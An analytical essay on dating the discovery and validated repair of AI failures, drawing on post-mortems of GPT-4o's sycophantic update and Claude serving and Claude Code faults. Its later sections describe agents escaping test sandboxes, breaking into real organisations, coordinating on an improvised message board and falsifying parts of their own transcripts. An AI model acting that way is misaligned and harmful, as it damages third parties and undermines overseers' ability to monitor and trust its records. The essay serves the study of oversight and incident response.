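# Dating the discovery of an AI failure and the validation of its fix

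## Which dates a repair time can be counted from and to

The repair latency of an AI failure, such as a chatbot flattering its users or a coding agent cheating on its tests, is the time from the failure's discovery to a validated fix. Validation means evidence that the failure has fallen to a stated rate under stated conditions. Neither end of the interval has an obvious date. Users can notice a failure before the company does, and the company can withdraw a misbehaving model long before anybody knows why it misbehaved. A repair latency is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which event counts as the discovery and what evidence counts as validation.

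Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour largely in *post-training*, the stage after a model's long initial training on written text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then applies *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A *system prompt* is a standing set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. To find out whether a model misbehaves, developers run it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. When no simple rule works, they use a *model grader*, a second AI model that reads and scores the answers.

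People want a figure for repair latency because an argument about how to release AI depends on it. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI reasons that, if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so the company should release systems step by step. It made the case again in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), arguing that no one can anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests. Both versions of the argument assume that people find and repair failures before those failures cause serious harm.

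Not everyone accepts the assumption. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", and contrasts his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears there is too little time left to iterate. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to where the company's argument puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it inclined OpenAI to release a model unless the evidence of immediate danger was incontrovertible.

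### Where the clock can start

People who run large online services faced the problem of choosing dates well before AI developers did. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* reports that engineers first had to agree on definitions and on start and end times. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) The repair time for an AI failure can be counted from at least six different dates.

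The earliest date is usually *onset*, when the failure first exists in a system that people test or use. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), a study of software security flaws, uses a later starting point. It counts a flaw only from when there is some chance of deployment, which excludes internal testing. That rule suits AI poorly because a developer's own staff may use a model for serious work before any customer sees it. *First occurrence* is the first time the failure happens to a user. This can be weeks after onset, since a model can have a bad tendency long before a conversation brings it out.

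A repair time can also be counted from the *first signal*, the earliest recorded sign that somebody could have acted on, such as a tester's remark or a user's complaint. Choosing this date takes some judgement, because testers make many remarks, most of them presumably unimportant, and it takes hindsight to pick out the one that mattered.

*Recognition* is the date on which the responsible organisation accepts that the failure is real. It can come much later. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 failures in a personal-assistant system that runs on language models. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In roughly 70% of cases, a person found the failure by reading the output, while the automated checks mostly reported no problem. Wu selected only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so the study cannot show how common such failures are. But a repair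 time counted from recognition excludes any period in which the failure went unnoticed.

The last two candidate dates are *disclosure*, when somebody makes the failure public, and the *first paper*, when researchers first describe that kind of failure in print.

In practice, people often use whichever date was recorded. Arbaugh and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases nobody can know when a flaw was first discovered, because the discoverer may never tell anyone. The software company GitLab defines its recovery times on a handbook page called *Incident Metrics*. It counts from when customers first felt the impact or, if nobody recorded that, from when staff declared an incident. Staff normally declare an incident after the impact begins, so using the declaration date makes the repair look faster.

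The dates also don't always fall in the same order. In Arbaugh and colleagues' model, a flaw's birth, discovery and first disclosure always occur in that order, but the correction, wide publicity and ready-made attack tools can then come in any order. The order varies even more for AI failures. Users can post complaints before the company accepts them, so disclosure can precede recognition. A paper can also precede onset, as when researchers describe a failure in one model and another company releases a model with the same failure years later.

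### Where the clock can stop

The earliest date a repair time can be counted to is that of the *mitigation*, a change that reduces harm without addressing the cause. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) says that the rollback, a return to an earlier version, is probably the most common general-purpose mitigation, and that its great advantage is that engineers can use it without fully understanding what went wrong. She would judge a team by its "time to mitigate" rather than its "time to fix", because users suffer only until the problem is mitigated, even if its cause is still unknown. For a chatbot, the mitigation may also be a filter or a sentence added to the system prompt.

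A recent proposal for regulators also ends the count at this point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report a "time-to-review-and-patch" for the AI agents they use internally. This is the total time from an agent's action to an automatic monitor's flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a mitigation. In the OpenAI incident that the paper uses as an illustration, these delays were at most 15 minutes, then three minutes, then two and a half hours until the run was killed. The total of under three hours is useful to know, but killing a run does not change the model.

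A *fix*, by contrast, addresses the cause, and the second possible end is the date on which the fix is in place. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, which compares several models of what happens to a security flaw over time, separates "fix ready" from "fix deployed". A vendor that runs the software itself can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, but customers who run their own copies must first hear of the fix and then install it. Both arrangements exist in AI. A company can replace the model behind its own chatbot overnight, but it cannot replace the copies of a model that people have downloaded. Old copies can do harm for a long time. Arbaugh and colleagues followed a flaw in phf, a small program that came with two widely used web servers. Corrections were available within weeks of the disclosure in February 1996, but reported break-ins rose sharply only in August and continued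 until November 1998.

Neither a mitigation nor a deployed fix is evidence that the failure has gone, so anyone who wants a *validated* fix has to look further along:

- *Benchmark passed.* The repaired model fails no more than a stated share of a known set of tests. This is cheap and easy to date, provided that the tests exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) points out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother. The developer must then build one, often from the very examples that guide the repair.
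- *Held-out evaluation passed.* The model passes a test that nobody used in making or choosing the fix.
- *In-the-wild rate shown to have fallen.* The failure has become rarer in real use. How rare is rare enough depends on the volume, for as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues, a very small failure rate still produces many failures over millions of uses. One bad answer in 100,000 comes to 500 a day in a service that gives 50 million answers.
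- *Cause shown to be removed.* This is the strictest end, because a failure can vanish from the tests while whatever produced it remains. For some failures this date may never come.

The order of these dates can also reverse. A rollback may return the in-the-wild rate to its old level within a day, before a repaired model exists.

### A kind of failure and a single case of it

A failure class is a general kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery of users. A failure instance is one occurrence of it in one model or release. In software security, MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* similarly distinguishes a "weakness", which is a type of error such as a missing check on who is asking for data, from a "vulnerability", which is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product. Many products can have the same weakness at different times, and patching one does not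 fix the others.

A class of failure can therefore be years old when an instance of it is days old. When OpenAI released its flattering update to ChatGPT in April 2025, its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in that model "for a while". Each round of post-training can bring an old failure back by a new route, so a company may repair every instance promptly and never eliminate the class. Something similar happened in the assistant that Wu studied. One pattern, in which an error occurs but nobody receives a warning in a form they can act on, appeared at least 28 times across the 22 incidents. It recurred at a roughly constant rate, in a new form each time, even as defences accumulated.

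The age of a class of failures also depends on how broadly someone defines it. "Flattery" is older than "praise for bad business plans" and much harder to declare fixed. MITRE keeps a list of more than 900 weaknesses, from the abstract to the very specific, and tells people who classify a flaw to pick a specific one wherever they can. Doing the same for AI failures would help, because otherwise anyone could get a long repair latency by choosing a broad enough name.

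### One failure, three repair times

Suppose that a company's assistant praises bad business plans. The company, the model and all the dates below are invented.

| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Academics describe the behaviour in other assistants | First paper |
| 28 February 2026 | The company starts testing a new model that has the tendency | Onset |
| 2 March 2026 | A tester notes that the model "agrees too fast" | First signal |
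| 9 March 2026 | The company releases the model, and a user gets bad praise | First occurrence |
| 16 March 2026 | Managers accept that the complaints are right | Recognition |
| 17 March 2026 | The company publishes a notice | Disclosure |
| 18 March 2026 | Engineers restore the old model | Mitigation |
| 13 April 2026 | A retrained model passes the company's new flattery test | Benchmark passed |
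| 20 April 2026 | The company releases the retrained model | Fix deployed |
| 2 June 2026 | The retrained model passes an outside group's test | Held-out evaluation passed |
| 14 June 2026 | A sample of real conversations shows the behaviour below the agreed rate | In-the-wild rate shown to have fallen |
| No date | Nobody has established what in the training caused it | Cause shown to be removed |

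The repair time is two days if counted from recognition to mitigation, three months from the first signal to the held-out evaluation, and three years from the first paper to the measured fall in real use. The company could cite two days in a press release and a critic could cite three years in an article, both using correct dates.

The three-year figure has its own defect, because it runs from a date for the whole class of failure to a date for one instance. Other companies' assistants may well be praising bad plans on 15 June 2026, in which case the class is still open and its latency is three years and still growing. The two-day figure uses the same model for both dates, although a strict reader would call it a time to mitigation rather than a repair latency, since nobody had validated a fix by 18 March.

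### What each choice is good for

Recognition is a fair starting point for judging an engineering team, because engineers cannot repair a failure nobody has told them about. Counted from recognition, the team in the example took two days to mitigate the failure and 35 to deploy a fix. But a company can shorten these times by being slow to admit a failure, so they need to be reported with the time before recognition. One such measure is the "time to detect" in O'Reilly's chapter, which starts when customers can first see the impact, even if the company's monitoring missed it. In the example, the time to detect is seven days.

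Users' exposure runs from the first occurrence to whatever stopped the harm, which is nine days here if the old model behaved well. The validation dates are the wrong end point for this period, because the rate had probably fallen weeks before the sample of 14 June showed that it had.

For a research field, repair time should be counted over the longest interval, from the first paper on the failure to a held-out result across many developers' models, or to a demonstration that the cause is gone. Even this interval can mislead. If researchers describe a failure three years before any released model shows it, their repair time grows by three years, even though the early description helped everyone.

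The case for step-by-step release looks strongest when repair time is counted from a late start date to an early end date. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) offers a more demanding version of this case. Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, compares models released in May 2025 with successors released in September and November. In the tests, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and a model grader judges the result. Scores improved greatly over those six months, and one failure, which his team had trained against, went to "essentially 0". He therefore counts from the release of a model with known faults to a test of a later model, which falls well short of measuring the failure rate in real use. He calls the measure very imperfect and allows that the models' ability to recognise a test had some effect on the scores, though he thinks it was minor.

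Sceptics have the strongest case when they count repair time from the first paper on a failure to the removal of its cause, because by that standard almost no failure has been repaired. The standard is too strict if a rollback has already stopped the harm, but about right if the worry is that the same cause will produce something worse in a more capable model.

Davidovič used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* to show that mean recovery times are a poor guide to trends, even for ordinary outages. Judging the argument for step-by-step release requires comparing how long users or bystanders are exposed to a failure with how long that failure takes to do serious damage. People can probably recover from nine days of bad business advice, but Pistillo and colleagues think that a delay of a couple of hours could already be severe when an AI agent has access to a company's own research systems.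 In their example of how the delay could grow, one incident sets off 5,000 flags and human reviewers get through about 50 a week, so clearing the backlog would take roughly two years.

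## Company post-mortems: who noticed first, and when

A post-mortem is a company's written account of what went wrong in its own product, when, and what staff did about it. Post-mortems are a natural source of repair times because a company logs changes to a running service and can look up when a fault was introduced and when it was removed. One post-mortem from OpenAI and two from Anthropic cover seven faults in total. They date the faults and repairs well but are much vaguer about when anyone first suspected a problem.

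### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI builds such an update from many small changes, which staff test separately and then combine. It initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

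The update did well on offline tests, the benchmarks that developers run before users see a model. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Some of the staff who spend time talking to each new model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it went with the users' ratings, which were a poor check on this failure because people often like being flattered.

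Researchers had described the general problem years earlier. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (December 2022), Perez and colleagues gave models an invented user's description of their own views, then asked the models for their opinion. The largest models usually gave the answer that matched the user's views, and training on human feedback did not remove the tendency. Sharma and colleagues found the same failure in five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023). They traced part of it to the human judgements used in training, in which people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. OpenAI described much the same mechanism 18 months later.

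Users, too, were complaining before the April update. According to Briefly's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone*, people had objected to GPT-4o's excessive praise since late March. Creative Collaboration (2025) published an article with the same title on 21 April, three days before the rollout began. eWeek traced the problem to a 27 March update. OpenAI's post-mortem covers only the update of 24 and 25 April, but in a post quoted in Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the "last few" updates.

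| Date | Event | What it marks | Time until the rollback ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Perez and colleagues measure sycophancy in language models | First paper | 2 years 4 months |
| Late March 2025 | Users complain of excessive praise | First signal, if this was the same failure | About a month |
| Before 24 April, no exact date | Testers say that the update feels "slightly off" | First signal inside OpenAI, with onset no later than this | More than 5 days |
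| 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout | First occurrence, at the earliest | 5 days |
| 25 April | Altman agrees with a user's complaint | Recognition, on the earliest reading | 4 days |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt that night | Recognition in OpenAI's account, and first mitigation | 2 days |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores the previous version, which takes about 24 hours | Second mitigation | – |
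| No date | OpenAI's accounts of spring 2025 give no test result for a repaired model | Validation | – |

The date of recognition depends on the source. OpenAI writes that its staff monitored the update for two days and that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that Altman responded to the complaint on the Friday, the day the rollout finished. A chief executive's reply to a user on social media perhaps doesn't mean the organisation had accepted that it had a problem, but counting from Friday instead of Sunday doubles the latency from two days to four.

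The complaints of late March matter more because they affect the dates of both the onset and the fix. If those users had noticed the same failure in a milder form, it began about four weeks earlier than the post-mortem suggests. In that case, the rollback also returned everyone to a version that some users already found too flattering, which was a fix only if the earlier rate of flattery was acceptable. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced but published no measurements of either version, so the dates alone cannot establish when the failure began or whether the rollback fixed it.

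None of the short figures measures the time to a validated fix. When OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the rollback, the company was still testing new fixes and revising how it used feedback in training. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process only after the rollback. Fortune (2025) quoted Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, who thought fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models. The change to the system prompt was an even weaker fix. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out in The Decoder (2025) that a company cannot simply switch off a tendency that fine-tuning has put into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

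### Three faults in serving Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's Claude models run on three kinds of chip, and a good deal of software sits between the user's request and the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in that software. The bugs made the model seem worse to users, though none involved retraining it.

The *routing bug* began on 5 August, when some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of people who used Claude Code,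 its programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The *corruption bug* came from a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The *token-selection bug* sometimes made the software discard the word that the model ranked most likely to come next.

| | Routing bug | Corruption bug | Token-selection bug |
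|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| First signal | Early August, if those complaints concerned this bug | Not known | Not known |
| Anthropic starts investigating | Late August | Late August | Late August |
| First repair | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September, for the model Haiku 3.5 |
| Last repair with a date | 18 September, on Amazon's cloud service | 2 September | 12 September, for the model Opus 3 |
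| Onset to first repair | 30 days | 8 days | About 10 days |
| Onset to last dated repair | 44 days | 8 days | About 18 days |
| Validation | No figures published | No figures published | No figures published |

Users noticed first here as well. They began complaining of worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints may not all have been about the routing bug, which at that time affected fewer than one in a hundred requests to one model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a post in which Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised for other capacity and reliability problems in July and August. Those problems could also have prompted some of the early August complaints.

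Anthropic also kept a public log during the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), which allows a partial check on the post-mortem. The two documents give different starting points. According to the post-mortem, rising complaints led to an investigation in late August. According to the log entry of 9 September, Anthropic opened a formal incident the previous week, which was also when the routing fix went in. Anthropic therefore fixed the routing bug 30 days after it began, perhaps a week after starting the investigation, and at most a few days after opening the incident.

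The log also shows that the company revised its account of the incident. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that Anthropic had already reported a bug that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, apparently the corruption bug. On 9 September it announced two more bugs and called both resolved. Three days later it added that one of the two also affected Opus 3, so a repair date taken from the 9 September entry would have been too early for that model. The log marks the whole incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the routing fix had fully reached customers who use Claude through Amazon.

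The delay lasted a month because Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare failures also have little effect on an average score. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them gets a useless answer, the score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy tests. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, since a test run elsewhere may never encounter a misrouted request.

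Privacy rules slowed the engineers too. Anthropic restricts when its staff can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the bad answers they were investigating. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine. InfoQ also quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). He thought Anthropic was responding by relying even more on evaluations of the whole model.

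The token-selection bug goes back further, and it shows how hard it is to confirm that a cause is gone. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one from the likeliest. In December 2024 engineers noticed that, with the randomness turned off, the most probable token sometimes went missing on TPU chips. They added a workaround. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to mismatched arithmetic. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest.

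On 26 August they released code that corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. Removing it exposed a second bug that it had hidden since December. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the top-ranked tokens, and under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results.

The engineers had met the strictest definition of a fix by finding a real cause, writing a short program that reproduced it, and removing it. They were wrong only in thinking there was no other cause. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with a slightly slower exact one, and worked with the compiler's developers on the underlying bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it never managed to reproduce the fault on that model, so that repair may have been unnecessary.

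### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default *effort*, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to use no more than 25 words between actions and normally no more than 100 in a final answer.

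| | Lower effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Repair | 7 April | 10 April | 20 April |
| Onset to repair | 34 days | 15 days | 4 days |
| Start of investigation (early March) to repair | About 5 weeks | About 5 weeks, of which 3 came before the bug existed | About 6 weeks, nearly all before the change |
| Anthropic publishes its explanation | 23 April | 23 April | 23 April |
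| Explanation to repair | −16 days | −13 days | −3 days |

The rows that count from the investigation make little sense for two of the three faults. Anthropic was already looking into complaints in early March, when only the effort change was in place, so those complaints cannot have been about the lost reasoning or the length limit. Some may not have been about the effort change either, since the company again had trouble telling them apart from ordinary negative feedback. A complaint that "Claude got worse" doesn't identify the defect. To date the first signal of each fault, somebody would have to match the symptoms in the complaints, such as forgetfulness after a long pause, to the bug that causes them.

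Complaints also continue after faults end. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, yet on 14 April *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that heavy users were angry. Two days later, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) described several weeks of complaints, including a widely shared post in which a senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering. Press coverage would therefore also be a poor guide to the date of the repair.

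The effort change is an odd thing to call a failure. Anthropic made it deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company's own tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers, and it told users about the change in a notice inside the program, so there was no hidden defect to discover. Over the next 34 days, it learned that its customers disagreed with the trade-off. It is debatable whether that period should be called repair latency.

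By contrast, Anthropic had to search for the cause of the lost reasoning, and needed more than a week to find and confirm it. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automatic reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7 and had enough surrounding code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The test covered only one bug, which the testers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many such bugs an automatic reviewer would catch in advance.

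The length limit was in place for the shortest time, and it is the clearest case of a company finding the fault through its own tests. Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks without seeing any decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the limit immediately.

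A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 70% of a set of programming tasks and a change lowers this to 67%. With separate random samples of tasks for each version, a tester needs about 1,900 tasks per version for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number, but a test of 200 tasks could easily show no difference. The earlier tests may also have included too few tasks on which short answers do damage. Anthropic's account fits either explanation. In both cases "no regressions" meant only that those particular tests had not detected one, and the same limit applies when a company offers this evidence that a repair has worked.

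### What a rollback can repair

Five of the seven repairs mainly undid a recent change: those for the GPT-4o update, the corruption bug, the token-selection bug, the lower effort and the length limit. The other two, for the routing bug and the lost reasoning, corrected faulty code.

A repair is easiest to date when it reverts a known change, which is why the companies could date these repairs to the day. Their records show when each change was made and when it was undone, and, as Mace pointed out, nobody has to understand the failure first. Engineers also have some idea how the old version will behave, because people have already used it. A new fix has no such history, so somebody has to design a test for it.

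A revert is a fix only if it removes the cause of the failure; otherwise it is a mitigation. Lowering the default effort made answers worse, and raising it again removed the cause completely. The GPT-4o rollback removed a model that training had made sycophantic, but it did not change the training process. If OpenAI had trained its next update with the same mixture of reward signals, that model might well have been sycophantic too. The company knew this, so it also promised to change its training and its release tests, but the post-mortem gives no completion date for those changes.

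A rollback also requires a good earlier version, and for failures learned in training there may not be one. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in large models generally, so a company that wanted to remove it in 2022 could not go back to an equally capable model without it. The onset of these failures is also harder to date, because a tendency can build up gradually over a long training run and appear only in certain conversations, whereas a bad setting starts doing harm when an engineer deploys it. Retraining takes time and can introduce new faults, and with no old version to copy, the developer must test the new model to show that it is better.

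For these reasons, the figures in the tables, from 4 days to 44, are not a sound basis for estimating how long failures learned in training take to repair. Six of the seven faults lay in software, settings or instructions around the model. The seventh came from training, but OpenAI's dates for it cover the withdrawal of a model rather than a repair. The cases support only the narrower claim that a company can reverse a bad change to its own service within days of connecting it with the harm. Making that connection took most of the time, at least for the routing bug.

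### How far to trust a company's own account

The company responsible wrote each of these documents after the event, about a failure it had chosen to describe. That is a reason for caution, but the documents contain a lot that no outsider could have found out. OpenAI admitted that it overrode its testers' misgivings, and Anthropic disclosed that it had removed the workaround that was hiding one of its bugs. Companies have little reason to invent such embarrassing details, so these are probably true. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, some readers of the Claude Code post-mortem credited Anthropic for publishing so much, though the overall discussion was heated (InfoQ, 2026).

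The post-mortems give exact days for deployments and repairs, because software records them. They date what people knew more loosely, as "early August", "late August" or "early March", and give no date for the testers' remark about GPT-4o. A reader can therefore calculate the time from onset to repair fairly well, but can only guess how long the repair took after the first signal or after recognition. Those two intervals would show how quickly a company reacts to a warning.

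Hindsight particularly affects the first signal. OpenAI now regards its testers' unease as a hint of something important. But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt that an update was slightly off when it later turned out to be fine. If they said this about every update, the remark was useless as a warning, and it would be unfair to count the repair time from it. But OpenAI ignored a very good warning if testers had never said this before.

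The companies were also defending themselves. Customers suspected Anthropic of quietly making Claude worse to save computing power, and in both post-mortems it denied ever doing so on purpose. Its explanations are detailed and plausible, and the bugs would account for many of the complaints. Outsiders cannot check whether they account for all of them, because only Anthropic has the traffic records. For the 2025 incident, outsiders can at least consult the public log, which was written at the time. The log and the post-mortem differ by only a day on when the token-selection bug began and ended, which is mildly reassuring.

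Whether a failure gets a post-mortem may depend on whether customers complain. In these three cases, customers could see that something was wrong, disliked it and complained in public until the company had to respond. The sycophantic GPT-4o nearly went without a post-mortem because users in the A/B test liked it. Users are unlikely to report a failure that pleases them, or one that an AI agent makes when nobody is watching, so a company may learn of such failures only by searching its old logs.

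## Log reviews: incidents found months after they happened

When an AI company tests a model, it usually keeps a transcript of everything the model wrote, the actions it took and what the computer returned, but an incident can go unnoticed until somebody reads the transcript. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its old transcripts and learned that Claude models had broken into the computers of real organisations during safety tests. One of the break-ins had happened at least six months earlier.

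The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice computer to retrieve secret data, called the flag. Developers use these exercises before a release to find out how much damage a model could do in a hacker's hands, so they switch off the filters that normally block such work. The exercise takes place in a *sandbox*, an environment that is supposed to have no uncontrolled connection to the outside world.

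### The breach that prompted the search

In July 2026, during tests of this kind, OpenAI's models found a way out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives several dates that could count as the discovery date. Willison adds another, the day Hugging Face announced the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until containment |
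|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to a compromised internal server | 15 |
| 11 July | Agents begin to break into Hugging Face | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose model was responsible | 4 |
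| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with Hugging Face, informs the company and starts containment | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident | – |

Containment took a day if counted from 19 July, but eight weeks if counted from late May. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI noticed it.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The alert of 27 June was much clearer than the remarks of GPT-4o's testers. Responders investigated it, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. But the agents did not attack Hugging Face until two weeks later, so 27 June is a fair date for the discovery that agents were misusing an internal server, but not for the discovery of the break-in.

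On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI staff took the server offline and blocked the routes that the agents had used, and on 7 July they restarted the tests. On 8 July, agents began getting out by another route. OpenAI had repaired one security flaw within about a day, which is fast. But the repair was at best a mitigation of the agents' habit of looking for a way out, and it held for a day.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has checked part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own detection process, so OpenAI is the only source for the late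 May warning and the detection date.

METR also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. This is a problem for anyone who dates failures from logs, which people usually treat as neutral records. All the falsifications they saw were small, and they probably don't affect the main dates, because Hugging Face had noticed the break-in independently.

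### Four incidents in Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, when the first suspicious transcripts turned up. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. All three involved exercises from Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it with access.

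Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In its assessment of 9 September, it explains that the first review had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and that this search missed a set of them. Staff found the set while collecting files for METR, an outside reviewer that had agreed to investigate but had not properly started.

| Model | Incident | Found | Occurrence to discovery | Occurrence to disclosure |
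|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 182–242 days | 221–251 days |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Probably April | 24 July | 85–114 days | 91–120 days |
| Internal research model | Probably June | 24 July | 24–53 days | 30–59 days |
| Mythos 5 | No published date, but April at the earliest | 24 July | At most 114 days | At most 120 days |

The ranges are wide because Anthropic dates the incidents only by month, if at all. It places the earliest of the first three in April without naming the model, and Opus 4.7 is the oldest model of the three. The June date comes from the research model's reasoning, which mentions June 2026 as the date on the systems it could see.

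These lags are a poor measure of how hard the incidents were to find. Once staff looked, they found three in a day. The rest of the time passed before an announcement by a competitor, OpenAI, gave them a reason to look. If OpenAI had disclosed its incident in September, Anthropic's lags might have been two months longer with the same logs and staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, so a company that does not look has nothing to report.

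Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either until Anthropic told them, and on 30 July the company was still trying to reach the third. Hugging Face did notice its own break-in, but these cases suggest that a developer can't rely on victims to detect an incident.

Yet there were signs on the day of each incident. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 outside machines ran it. The site's security system removed the package within an hour, though apparently nobody connected it with Claude. Early in that run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up its task eight times, but a fault in the testing software prevented it.

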